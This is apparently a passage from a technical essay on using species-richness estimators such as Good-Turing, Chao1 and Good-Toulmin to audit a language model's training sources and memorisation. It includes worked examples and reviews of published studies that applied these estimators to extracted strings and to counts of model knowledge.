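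The probability cut-off depended heavily on the length of the ending. To pass at the 0.1% level, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 95% from the model. A 50-token ending needed only about one in 112,000, because new passages almost never scored that high. After subtracting the expected false positives, the team estimated that 2.64% of the 50-token endings were memorised, compared with 1.06% of the 10-token endings. Long passages gave more evidence of memorisation, although the model reproduced them less often.

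The score in the formula need not be a probability, so an auditor could also use the formula for tracing. The auditor would compare the model's outputs with controls, which would be new texts of the same kind and length, and score each text by its longest match with the known sources or by its similarity to them in meaning. Some coincidental matches are fairly long. Barmina and colleagues checked that none of their everyday and specialised prompts occurred in full in the training data, yet the prompts shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The longest run was 49 tokens.

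Human writing may be a poor control for testing model outputs, because models seem to use more stock phrases than people do. Barmina's team cites a finding by Merrill and colleagues that model text contains fewer new runs of five or more tokens than human text does. Some of that difference may come from copying. But if some comes from stock phrases, human controls would produce too few coincidental matches, and the auditor would set the cut-off too low.

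Controls that contain training text cause the opposite error. Cooper's team found that 12 of their 5,000 new Wikipedia passages included text from before the cut-off date. Most of these had very high scores, which made the test much harder to pass. Removing the 12 raised the estimated share of memorised 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06% at the test's strictest level.

A source that fails the test may still have been in the training data. The team also compared books that Llama 3.1 70B was trained on with newer books by the same authors, using each newer book's highest score as the cut-off. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, even though each attempt began with the preceding words of the book. An auditor who traces only ordinary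 outputs will therefore see little of what a model has memorised.

### What the errors do to the counts

In the example with 1,000 outputs, the tracer found 620 matches, of which 20 were false. If the catalogue contains millions of documents, a coincidental match will usually be to a document that no other output matches, so most false matches will look like singletons. If all 20 do, removing them would leave 11 singletons among 600 matches, instead of 31 among 620. The estimated chance that the next match comes from a catalogued source not yet seen would fall from 5% to 1.8%. False matches make up only 3% of all matches, but they nearly triple the estimate. They can also distort the overlap between two lists.

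When the tracer misses a match, it counts an output from a known source as unmatched. In the example, it misses 20% of the outputs that come from the catalogue, and these make up 150 of the 380 unmatched outputs. Missed matches also change how often each source seems to occur. A source with two outputs in the sample has a 32% chance of looking like a singleton and a 4% chance of being missed entirely. If ten sources had one output each and another ten had two each, the tracer would find, on average, about 11 singletons and six pairs, and would miss two or three sources entirely. These figures assume that the tracer is equally likely to miss any output. In practice, it could miss every output from a source that the model always paraphrases, however often the model used that source.

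An auditor who knows both error rates can correct the total. Let C be the number of outputs that come from catalogued sources, out of n outputs in all. If the tracer misses a share m of these and falsely matches a share f of the rest, then:

matches = C(1 − m) + (n − C)f

Solving for C gives:

C = (matches − f·n) / (1 − m − f) = (620 − 80) / (1 − 0.2 − 0.08) = 750

The other 250 outputs must come from outside the catalogue, which lowers the upper limit on the unidentified share of outputs from 41.3% to 25%. The true share is still only 10% to 12%, because the tracer's error rates can't distinguish unidentified sources from new compositions.

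The corrected ceiling depends heavily on the miss rate. If the auditor believed that the tracer missed 10% of catalogued outputs, the ceiling would be 34%. A miss rate of 30% would lower the ceiling to 13%, and a miss rate of 35% would lower it to 5%, which is below the true figure. An auditor who overestimates the miss rate can therefore get a false ceiling.

Matched controls give the false-match rate, but the miss rate is harder to measure. Testing a tracer on exact copies overstates how well it works, as SimpleTrace's perfect record on exact text shows. A more realistic test would reword passages from the catalogue, as the study of renamed code did, and count how many the tracer misses. The auditor doesn't know how much the model rewords its sources, so it makes sense to test several degrees of rewording and report a ceiling for each.

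The table below lists the counts used in the later estimates. It extends the example with how often each catalogued source appeared and the results of two tests of the tracer, each on 500 texts.

| Count | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs traced | 1,000 | The auditor's sample of prompts |
| Outputs that match the catalogue | 620 | Tracer |
| Outputs that match nothing in the catalogue | 380 | Tracer |
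| Catalogued sources matched once (singletons) | 31 | Tracer, with duplicates grouped |
| Catalogued sources matched twice | 20 | Tracer, with duplicates grouped |
| Catalogued sources matched three times | 15 | Tracer, with duplicates grouped |
| Catalogued sources matched four or more times | 42, with 504 matches in all | Tracer, with duplicates grouped |
| False-match rate | 8% | 40 matches among 500 matched controls |
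| Miss rate | 20% | 100 misses among 500 reworded catalogue passages |
| Outputs that match the regulator's collection | 170 | Tracer, run on the second list |
| Outputs that match both lists | 120 | Comparison of the two sets of matches |

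## Extrapolating from how often each source turns up

Species estimators require a label for every observation, and 380 outputs in the example audit have none. To make the formulas easier to follow, suppose instead that an auditor traces all 1,000 outputs in a sample to 400 sources and counts how often each source turns up.

| Times a source turned up | Number of sources | Outputs from them |
|---|---|---|
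| 1 | 240 | 240 |
| 2 | 80 | 160 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 5 | 15 | 75 |
| 18 | 10 | 180 |
| 19 | 10 | 190 |

In the formulas below, n is the number of outputs (1,000) and S is the number of sources found (400). f1 is the number of singletons (240), f2 is the number of sources that turned up twice (80), and so on.

### The chance that the next source is new

The missing mass is the probability that output number 1,001 will come from a source outside the 400. The auditor can't examine that output yet, but can ask the same thing about each output already in the sample. Remove one output and look for its source among the other 999. If the source is still there, the removed output had added nothing new. If it has gone, the output was its only one, so the source was a singleton. Repeating this for all 1,000 outputs finds 240 whose source would have been new, which gives:

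missing mass ≈ f1 / n = 240 / 1,000 = 24%

This is the Good-Turing estimate, and Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, treats it as the simplest case of a leave-one-out estimator.

The number of singletons divided by the sample size, f1/n, estimates the missing mass because each source adds almost the same amount to both on average. A source that supplies a share p of the model's outputs is absent from the sample with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and adds p to the missing mass when it is absent, so its average contribution is p(1 − p)ⁿ. It is a singleton with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ to f1/n on average. These averages differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for any source rare enough to be missed. In a sample of 1,000 outputs, for example, a source with a share of 0.1% adds 0.0368% to both. Because the match holds for each source separately, the auditor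 doesn't need to know how many sources are common and how many are rare.

Turing's original problem had the same form. McAllester and Schapire's *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* recounts that users of the German navy's Enigma machine chose a three-letter sequence from a book that listed every such sequence in random order. People tended to pick entries that others had picked before, such as one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current entry had already been used. McAllester and Schapire also prove that the estimate's average differs from the average missing mass by at most 1/n, or 0.1 percentage points in the example.

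The same method corrects the shares of the sources that did turn up. The 240 singletons make up 24% of the sample, but the chance that the next output comes from one of them is only about 2 · f2 / n = 16%. If we remove one output from the sample and treat it as the next one, its source is a singleton in the remaining sample only if it turned up twice in the full sample. Each singleton's share is therefore closer to 0.07% than to 0.1%. A sample overstates the shares of the rare sources it includes, and the excess belongs to rare sources it missed.

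### A floor for the number of sources

The statistician Anne Chao published a simple estimate of the total number of species in 1984, now known as Chao1:

S + f1² / (2 · f2) = 400 + 240² / 160 = 760

The added term is the estimated number of unseen sources. This estimate assumes that all the rare sources are equally common, and that each turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size. The chances that such a source turns up zero, one or two times are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. There are a third as many pairs as singletons, so λ/2 = 1/3 and λ = 2/3. The estimated number of unseen sources is the number of singletons divided by λ, or 240 / (2/3) = 360.

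The formula underestimates the number of unseen sources if the rare sources differ in how common they are. Singletons and pairs come disproportionately from the more common of the rare sources, so they make the unseen sources look more common, and therefore fewer, than they are. Suppose 100 sources each turn up once on average and another 1,000 each turn up 0.1 times on average. A typical sample would have about 127 singletons and 23 pairs, so the formula would estimate about 353 unseen sources, but the real number would be about 942. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen sources is at least the square of the expected f1 divided by twice the expected f2, with equality only when all sources are equally common.

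Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, show that Chao1 is the first of a series of lower bounds. The later bounds also use f3, f4 and so on, which brings them closer to the true number but makes them vary more from sample to sample. In a cholera outbreak in an Indian village, 55 households had at least one case, and Chao1 estimates that 87 were infected. A single rate of infection fits those data, so the bound may be close to the truth. In tomato flowers, some genes are far more active than others. A sample contained 1,825 genes, and the Chao1 estimate is about 5,900, while the next bound in the series is 7,392.

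Training sources are probably more like the tomato genes, with a few very common and many rare, so Chao1 will probably fall well short of the true number. False matches can inflate the estimate, so Chao1 is a lower bound only if the labels are right. If 60 of the 240 singletons in the example are coincidental matches and the auditor removes them, 940 outputs remain, from 340 sources, of which 180 are singletons. The missing mass falls from 24% to 180 / 940 = 19%, and Chao1 falls from 760 to 340 + 180² / 160, or about 543. The estimated number of unseen sources drops by 44%, from 360 to about 203, although the errors affected only 6% of the outputs. Chao1 changes more than the missing mass because its formula squares f1.

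### How far ahead the counts can predict

An auditor may also want to know how many new sources another batch of outputs would reveal. If the new batch is t times as large as the first, the Good-Toulmin estimate is:

new sources ≈ t·f1 − t²·f2 + t³·f3 − t⁴·f4 + …

The series comes from the same kind of reasoning as Chao1. A source expected to turn up λ times per sample is absent from the first batch and present in the second with probability e^(−λ) · (1 − e^(−tλ)), which expands to e^(−λ) · (tλ − t²λ²/2 + t³λ³/6 − …). Without their signs and powers of t, the terms are the probabilities that the source turns up exactly once, twice, three times and so on. The sums of these probabilities over all sources are the expected values of f1, f2, f3 and so on, and the auditor substitutes the observed counts.

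For one further output, t is 1/1,000 and only the first term matters much, so the result is again the Good-Turing estimate. For 500 further outputs, the series gives about 102 new sources. For another 1,000, it gives 240 − 80 + 25 − 20 + 15 − 10 + 10 = 180. The same calculation gave Corbet his 75 new butterfly species. According to *Estimating the number of unseen species*, the typical error up to t = 1 is of the order of t√n, or about 32 sources for a second batch of 1,000.

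Within that range there is little reason to look for a better formula than Good-Toulmin. Eriksson proves that its worst-case squared error is at most twice the lowest that any reasonable estimator could achieve. One natural requirement is that if two expeditions visit places with no species in common, their separate forecasts should add up to the forecast from their combined data. Eriksson shows that among estimators with this and similar properties, only Good-Toulmin has a better worst-case rate of error than always predicting zero. He also derives prediction intervals for it, which had been an open problem.

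The series becomes unreliable when t is greater than 1. For 2,000 further outputs, t is 2, and the ten sources that turned up 19 times contribute 10 × 2¹⁹, or over five million. The sum is about 2.6 million new sources, although 2,000 outputs from one source each can add at most 2,000. If one of those ten sources had turned up 18 times instead of 19, the estimate would have been almost 800,000 lower. The formula is still right on average, but any single estimate depends too heavily on chance for an auditor to use.

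Stopping the series early doesn't solve the problem, because the answer depends on where the auditor stops. With t = 2, the total is 480 after one term, 160 after two, 360 after three, 40 after four and 520 after five. These totals overshoot and undershoot in turn, so Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu take a weighted average of them. In effect, they choose the stopping point at random and average over the possibilities. For the best of their versions, the stopping point is the number of heads in a series of coin tosses:

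number of tosses = ½ · log₃(n·t² / (t − 1)), chance of heads = 2 / (t + 2)

For n = 1,000 and t = 2, this means four tosses of a fair coin, after rounding up. The weights for stopping after zero, one, two, three and four terms are 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. The smoothed estimate is about 273 new sources. Eriksson rounds the number of tosses down, which gives 285. An older version by Efron and Thisted, with the settings that Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recommend for it, gives 271. The three estimates are close, but they could share an error.

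Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu prove that smoothing works for values of t up to roughly log n. *Estimating the unseen from multiple populations* (2017) notes that Valiant and Valiant reached the same range independently by a different method. The guarantee is weak near the top of this range. For n = 1,000, the natural logarithm is 6.9, so t = 7, or 7,000 further outputs, is roughly the limit. Leaving aside a constant factor, the worst-case error is about 11% of the number of further outputs when t = 2, and about 45% when t = 7. The second figure is little better than the 50% maximum error of an auditor who simply guessed that half of the further outputs would reveal a new source. With a million outputs in the first batch, the error at t = 7 falls to about 21%.

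To extrapolate twice as far with the same guaranteed accuracy, the auditor needs roughly the square of the original sample size. No estimator can avoid this, because every estimator does about this badly on some population. Corbet would have needed another expedition to get more data, but an auditor with access to the model can usually generate more outputs. OLMoTrace needs 4.5 seconds per answer, so tracing another 2,000 answers would take two and a half hours. Extrapolation is more useful to an auditor who has only a fixed set of outputs, such as chat logs that a court has ordered a developer to hand over.

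Forecasts further ahead need an assumption about how the sources' frequencies are distributed. Eriksson, like others before him, assumes a power law, under which the number of sources keeps growing as a fixed power of the sample size. He estimates that power as a = f1 / S, which gives a forecast of S · ((1 + t)ᵃ − 1) new sources. In the example a is 0.6, and the forecast is about 6,000 new sources in 100,000 further outputs. The counts in the example give some reason to doubt this figure. A power law with that exponent predicts about 48 sources that turn up twice, whereas the sample has 80. It also forecasts 206 new sources in the next 1,000 outputs, compared with 180 from Good-Toulmin, which makes no such assumption.

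### Why the missing mass has a ceiling and the number of sources has none

Suppose the model in the example also draws on a million obscure web pages, each the source of one output in every 100 billion. Together they supply 0.001% of all outputs. There is a 99% chance that none of them turns up in a sample of 1,000, so the auditor's table would almost certainly look the same with or without them. The missing mass would hardly change, but the number of sources would rise from perhaps 760 to more than a million.

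No sample can rule out a population like this. Good himself thought one can usually find only a lower bound on the number of species, because there may well be "a very large number of extremely rare species" (quoted by Mao and Lindsay). Mao and Lindsay formalize this as a theorem: if a method gives an upper limit that is correct at least 95% of the time for every possible population, that limit must often be infinite. When half of the sources have turned up, it must be infinite in at least about 60% of samples. An auditor who knows how many documents a developer used can take that number as a ceiling on the number of source documents, but for a corpus the size of OLMo 2's, the ceiling would be 3.2 billion.

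The missing mass behaves differently because a source must be both absent and common to add much to it. A source with a share of 1% has only a 0.004% chance of being absent from 1,000 outputs. The missing mass is therefore a sum of many small contributions, and the luck of the draw tends to average out. The estimate is stable too, because changing one output can change f1 by at most two. From these facts, McAllester and Schapire derive an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any distribution of sources, provided the draws are independent:

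missing mass ≤ f1 / n + (2√2 + √3) · √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The second term is then 4.56 × 0.064, or 29.2 percentage points, and the limit in the example is 53.2%.

Later work has reduced this. *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error*, by McAllester and Ortiz, gives a simpler proof of a stronger result. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which applies the estimate to facts in training data, lists the improved inequalities in an appendix. Combining them replaces the second term with (1 + √2) · √(ln(2/δ) / n), which is 14.7 points in the example. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) gives a two-sided version, with 4 in place of 2 inside the logarithm.

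A much narrower interval is available for large samples with many rare sources. Zhang and Zhang (2009), in *Asymptotic normality of a nonparametric estimator of sample coverage*, study a formula by the statistician Warren Esty:

f1 / n ± 1.96 · √(f1 · (1 − f1/n) + 2 · f2) / n

They prove that it is valid for large samples exactly when three conditions hold. The expected number of singletons and pairs must keep growing as the sample grows, singletons must not make up almost all of the sample, and a few moderately rare sources must not dominate the uncertainty.

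| Result | Distributions it covers | 95% limits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| McAllester and Schapire | Any | At most 53.2% |
| McAllester and Ortiz, combined as above | Any | At most 38.7% |
| *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* | Any | 7.9% to 40.0% |
| Zhang and Zhang | Those with many rare sources, in large samples | 20.4% to 27.6% |

The limits are wide more because they have to be proved for every distribution than because the estimate is weak. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the worst-case mean squared error of Good-Turing is at most 0.618/n, so its typical error at n = 1,000 is no more than about 2.5 percentage points. No other estimator can guarantee a typical error below about 1.6 points. With 240 singletons and 80 pairs, the narrow interval is probably reasonable. An auditor who has to defend the figure against a hostile expert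 in court might still prefer 38.7%, since nobody can dispute it by proposing an unusual distribution.

The limits that hold for any distribution are all in percentage points, so they are weak when the missing mass is small. If the sample contained no singletons, the estimate would be zero but the improved limit would still be 14.7%. Bringing that limit below 1% would take about 215,000 outputs with no singletons. There is also no general guarantee about the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that, for some distributions, this ratio doesn't settle down to 1 however large the sample. If the estimate is 0.1%, an auditor can therefore be confident that the true figure is close to zero, but it could still be several times the estimate.

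Data on tomato genes show the asymmetry. Zhang and Zhang estimated the missing mass at 55.8%, with a 95% interval from 53.9% to 57.8%. For the number of genes, Mao and Lindsay could give a lower confidence limit of about 4,400 but no upper limit.

### The cost of refining the estimate

The Good-Turing estimate uses only f1, although the sample has other counts. Lee and Böhme show that f1/n is the first term of a longer series for the expected missing mass:

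f1/n − f2/C(n, 2) + f3/C(n, 3) − …

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. An estimator that uses the full series has almost no bias, and what remains shrinks exponentially as the sample grows. The first term alone already has very little bias, so the correction is small. In the example, C(1,000, 2) is 499,500, so the second term lowers the estimate by 0.016 percentage points, from 24% to 23.98%. The standard error from random sampling is much larger, at about 1.9 percentage points.

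Lee and Böhme consider the variance of the full series too high for practical use. In their tests, its mean squared error for the missing mass was about the same as Good-Turing's, because nearly all the error came from variance. McAllester and Schapire had reached a similar conclusion about a shorter correction that subtracts a second term. The Good-Toulmin series also has a small bias, but its variance is a worse problem and makes it useless beyond t = 1.

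Lee and Böhme therefore tried to reduce the variance by accepting a little bias. The expected missing mass can be written in many equivalent ways, each giving a different estimator. They searched for the estimator with the lowest estimated error on a given sample using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly alters the best candidates and keeps the improvements. The search took about seven minutes on average. When there were at least as many observations as classes, the resulting estimators beat Good-Turing in over 93% of runs, and their mean squared error was roughly 80% of Good-Turing's. That lowers the typical error by about a tenth, which would reduce it from 1.9 points to 1.7 in the example.

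An auditor may gain less than that, because the search first has to guess the distribution using Good-Turing and Chao's estimate of the number of unseen classes. In the test most like a web corpus, which had a few very common classes, many rare ones, and half as many observations as classes, the error averaged 103% of Good-Turing's. An estimator tuned on that distribution also did very badly when the team applied it to one with equally common classes. Collecting more outputs would improve the estimate more reliably, since doubling the sample cuts the standard error by nearly a third if the proportions stay the same.

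### What the estimates assume

All these formulas assume that each output is an independent draw. Suppose the auditor collects ten answers to each of 100 prompts, all ten answers to a prompt come from the same source, and each prompt draws on a different source. Every observed source then turns up ten times. There are no singletons, so the estimated missing mass is zero, but the next prompt is likely to bring a new source. The confidence limits would also be wrong, because the sample contains 100 independent draws, not 1,000.

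Eriksson makes the same point about butterflies, which tend to cluster with others of their own species, so independence is more plausible between different days' catches than between individual butterflies. An auditor can likewise treat each prompt as one draw and count each source at most once per prompt. Eriksson shows that many guarantees for forecasting new species still hold under this approach, with no assumption about how species cluster within a day, as long as the number of species in a single draw has an upper limit. Without that limit, prediction can be hopeless, as when all the animals in a region live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none.

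The population also has to stay the same. The 24% applies to further outputs of the same model, with the same settings and mix of prompts. OLMo 3 copied from its corpus far more often without a prompt than when prompted with everyday sentences, so a missing mass estimated in one setting would be a poor guide to the other. If the developer updates the model during sampling, the counts mix two populations, and perhaps neither has a missing mass of 24%.

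Finally, each output needs one correct label. The confidence limits allow for chance in the draws but not for the tracer's mistakes. In the example, the 60 false matches moved the estimate from 24% to 19%, which is outside the interval of 20.4% to 27.6% that the auditor would have reported. A larger sample narrows the interval without improving the labels, so it can make an incorrect figure look more certain.

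Some outputs combine several sources, so a single label can't describe them. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) adapts the Good-Turing method to draws that carry several labels. It estimates the average number of new sources in the next output, which can be greater than 1. The paper also gives a confidence interval that holds for any sample size. Like most earlier work on such data, it assumes that one source's presence in an output doesn't affect another's, which is doubtful for sources on the same subject.

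Labels can also be a matter of degree when the tracer compares meanings. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) replaces "the same source" with "within a set distance". The estimate is then the fraction of outputs with no other output within that distance, so the auditor doesn't need to name any sources. Yi covers the related chance that the next output resembles a value that turned up exactly k times (k ≥ 1). He proves that overlaps between groups of similar values don't make the worst-case error grow any faster than in the ordinary case, but his proof requires the auditor to fix the similarity rule in advance. Neither result helps the auditor choose the distance, so the auditor must still choose between loose and strict rules, as when grouping unmatched outputs.

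In the earlier audit, the estimated missing mass among the 620 outputs that matched the catalogue was 5%, with a 95% upper limit of 23.6% that holds whatever the distribution. The tracer found 108 sources, of which 31 turned up once and 20 twice, so the Chao1 estimate is that 132 or more catalogued sources were behind the outputs. If the 20 false matches are all sources that turned up once, removing them lowers that figure to 91.

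## What happened when these estimators were tried on language models

Researchers have used species estimators on language models to count memorised strings, theorems, diseases and distinct answers to a question. None of these trials counted training sources. They are still useful to an auditor because the researchers in several of them could measure how far off a forecast was, either by sampling further or by holding back part of the sample.

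### A forecast of memorised strings

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) studied how much training text a model can reproduce word for word. They generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models and counted the distinct 50-token strings that also occurred in that model's training data. They chose that length after comparing the largest training set with news articles too recent to be in any of the training data. Apart from quotations, the two never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens, and the team doubled that to be safe. The models are now several generations old, but their age matters little for a test of the estimators.

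The team first considered splitting the sample in two and using the overlap, as biologists do with marked fish. They rejected this because a model produces some strings far more often than others, which makes the estimate much too low. Instead they used Chao1 and a method they call sequential Good-Turing, which estimates the chance that the next memorised string is new, simulates one draw with that chance, adds the result to the counts and repeats. They stopped the simulation after 10 million generations, so its result is a forecast for a sampling run of that length, not an estimate of the total.

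| Model | Distinct strings in a billion tokens | Chao1 | Sequential Good-Turing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 6B | 591,475 | 2,290,163 | 3,564,957 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 2,410,939 | 4,366,732 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 4,233,785 | 6,762,021 |
| RedPajama 7B | 2,899,995 | 5,867,859 | 11,329,930 |

For GPT-Neo 6B, the team then generated about 500 times as much text and found over 30 million distinct strings. Chao1 gives only a lower bound, so this doesn't contradict it, but the bound was less than a thirteenth of the number found. The Good-Turing estimate was less than an eighth of that number, and two other estimators from ecology gave about 2.5 million.

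The estimates also ranked two of the models in the wrong order. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct strings than GPT-Neo 6B, and both estimators predicted that it would stay ahead. With much more sampling, Pythia began to repeat itself and GPT-Neo overtook it. The early counts gave some indication of this, since Chao1 multiplied GPT-Neo's count by 3.9 and Pythia's by only 3.0, but the difference was too small to reverse the order.

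A forecast for 500 times the sample size was unlikely to succeed. About 0.22% of GPT-Neo's billion tokens belonged to memorised strings, so the sample contained at most about 2.2 million observations. Smoothed forecasts have guarantees only up to roughly 15 times the size of such a sample, because the limit is set by the natural logarithm of the number of observations, here 14.6. Nasr and colleagues report that Good-Turing became accurate for GPT-Neo only after they had extracted about 500 million memorised strings, counting repeats, and an auditor who can collect that many has little need for the forecast.

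### What a sample of singletons can't show

The same team extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages from ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), counting only text they found in their own collection of web data. Good-Turing gave a lower bound of 1.5 million distinct memorised 50-token strings. Nasr and colleagues call this "likely an exceptionally poor estimate" and advise against using it. They had well under a thousandth of the data the estimator had needed for GPT-Neo.

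The repeat counts show why the estimate was so weak. Over 93% of the memorised strings turned up once, 4% turned up twice and roughly 3% turned up three or more times. Almost all the information a sample provides about unseen strings comes from how many strings turned up once and how many turned up twice, and very different populations can produce the same two counts.

Suppose the model can produce 118,000 rare strings, all equally likely, and each appears 0.086 times on average in a sample of this size. We would expect about 9,300 singletons and 400 pairs. We would expect about the same counts if the model could instead produce 28,000 strings that each appear 0.185 times on average and another 10 million that each appear 0.0005 times. Chao1 gives about 118,000 strings in both cases, which is right for the first population and about 85 times too low for the second.

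Yet the auditor would need far more data to tell the two populations apart. In both, the chance that the next memorised output is a new string is between 91% and 92%, and a second sample of the same size would add about 8,900 new strings. After 100 times as much sampling, the first population would be almost exhausted at 118,000 strings, while the second would have produced over 500,000.

To get a better estimate of the total, Nasr and colleagues assumed that ChatGPT's output would follow the same curve as GPT-Neo's, which gave hundreds of millions of memorised strings, or about a gigabyte of text. This method replaces a statistical extrapolation with a comparison between two models, so its accuracy depends on how similar they are.

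That estimate implies that the strings overlap heavily, because a gigabyte divided among hundreds of millions of strings is only a few bytes each, whereas 50 tokens of English take up around 200 bytes. A copied passage of 100 tokens contains 51 different 50-token strings, and they all turn up together, so they are not independent draws. An auditor who counted passages instead would have a smaller sample, but its size would better reflect the number of independent draws.

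### A forecast of theorems and diseases

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a species estimator to measure how much a model knows. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Generation: ask the model for a list of 20 theorems, 30,000 times, or a list of 50 diseases, 3,000 times.
2. Verification: discard any name that doesn't appear in a reference source, such as Wikipedia for theorems or the Disease Ontology, a standard catalogue of human diseases.
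3. Clustering: merge different names for the same item, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
4. Counting: record how many items turned up once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Extrapolation: use a smoothed Good-Toulmin estimate to forecast how many new items would turn up in 100 times as many queries, and add them to the items already seen.

The table gives the results for seven of the nine models.

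| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Diseases seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 589 | 1,096 |
| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 523 | 706 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 1,777 | 7,564 |
| Llama 3 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 1,374 | 3,002 |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 859 | 1,276 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 763 | 763 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 193 | 752 |

Li and colleagues make a reasonable case for the method. Models that are asked for theorems mostly list the famous ones, so a plain count misses theorems that rarely come up. To test the forecasts, they shuffled the responses, used a half, a third or a quarter of them to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain, and repeated this 100 times. The predictions closely matched the actual numbers. GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o, but the extrapolation put GPT-4o ahead. Li and colleagues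 find this ranking more plausible because GPT-4o had more training data. They limit the method to items that a program can count and check, and acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

### The hundredfold extrapolation

The tests on held-back data cover forecasts up to three times the size of the sample (t = 3), but the published totals use t = 100. With 600,000 requested theorem names, the logarithmic limit on t is about 13. At t = 100, the error bound of Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, again leaving aside a constant factor, gives a worst-case error of about 89% of the number of further draws, compared with 50% for guessing half that number.

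Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because their estimates changed little beyond about t = 80. However, their formula levels off for any data. It uses only the first few counts, usually up to f8, where f1 is again the number of singletons. As t grows, the estimated number of unseen items approaches:

8·f1 − 28·f2 + 56·f3 − 70·f4 + 56·f5 − 28·f6 + 8·f7 − f8

Each singleton adds 7.57 items to the estimate at t = 80 and 7.65 at t = 100. It can never add more than 8, so the plateau would appear even if the model could name millions more theorems.

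The large weights also make the estimate sensitive to small changes in the counts. At t = 100, a theorem that appeared three times adds about 52 to the estimate, while one that appeared four times subtracts about 65. If a single theorem had appeared four times instead of three, GPT-4o's estimated number of unseen theorems would have fallen from 487 to 369.

This fragility probably explains some contradictions in the results. In four of their 18 pairs of forecasts, Li and colleagues predicted more unseen items in a category than in a broader category that contains it, which is impossible. For Mistral 7B, they forecast 1,234 unseen diseases that affect a particular part of the body but only 417 unseen diseases of all kinds. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same two forecasts were 95 and zero. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, they forecast more unseen theorems than unseen items in a broader group that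 includes theorems, laws, lemmas and formulas.

### Knowledge or variety

Even an accurate forecast would not necessarily measure knowledge. By KnowSum's estimate, GPT-4o knows about as many theorems as Mistral 7B and fewer than Llama 3 3B, and barely a third as many diseases as the Llama model. DeepSeek-V3, which is far larger than either small model, appears to know only 241 theorems. It is much more likely that the larger models know many theorems they didn't list than that they know so few.

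The most frequent answers support this. Although the prompt asked for rare theorems, GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times in 30,000 queries. Dividing such counts by the published shares gives the approximate number of valid answers from each model. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave about 461,000 valid answers in the broader group but only 122 different items. GPT-4o gave about 536,000, covering 974 items. Mistral 7B covered 1,313 items in only about 17,000 valid answers, perhaps because its lists were more erratic. Two of its eight most frequent "theorems" were "Theorem" and "List of Theorems", so the verification step let some errors through.

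The unequal samples cause a further problem for the ranking. A forecast to a hundred times the sample size covers about 1.7 million valid answers for Mistral and about 54 million for GPT-4o, so the two totals of about 1,190 theorems refer to very different amounts of output.

The estimates also depend on how the researchers queried the model. Clearer instructions, longer lists and more random sampling all raised the estimated total, and Li and colleagues chose their settings partly for this reason. Changing the sampling settings alters the variety of a model's output without changing what the model has stored. Li and colleagues also use KnowSum without the verification step to measure variety, asking models to invent a dream job or describe a use for language models. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest totals on these tasks too, which the team attributes to more deterministic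 output.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* gives a more direct reason to distinguish a model's output from its knowledge. When models answered a question wrongly or expressed uncertainty, the correct answer was often among the candidates they had given a high probability. A count of final answers would miss that knowledge, and KnowSum would recover it only if the correct answer eventually appeared in a sample.

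### Shorter forecasts and smaller populations

The estimators have done better on easier problems. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. They measured how widely a model's answers spread over different meanings, which is a sign of uncertainty. Ten answers usually miss some meanings, so the plain measure is too low. For comparison, they used a measure based on 100 answers and the model's own probabilities.

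Correcting for missing meanings with Good-Turing reduced the average squared error in all 20 combinations of model and question set. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 1.31, and combining Good-Turing with a second estimator reduced it to 0.73. The answers to a typical question have few possible meanings, so even ten answers cover much of the population.

McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings as k·n / (n − f1), where k is the number of meanings seen, n is the number of answers, and f1 is the number of singletons, or meanings seen only once. If ten answers have four meanings, two of them singletons, the estimate is 40 / 8 = 5. The formula assumes that unseen meanings are as common, on average, as those already seen. They are usually rarer, so the estimate will usually be too low. If all ten answers differ, the formula divides by zero, and the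 team uses the second estimator instead. The ChatGPT sample, with 93% singletons, was close to this case.

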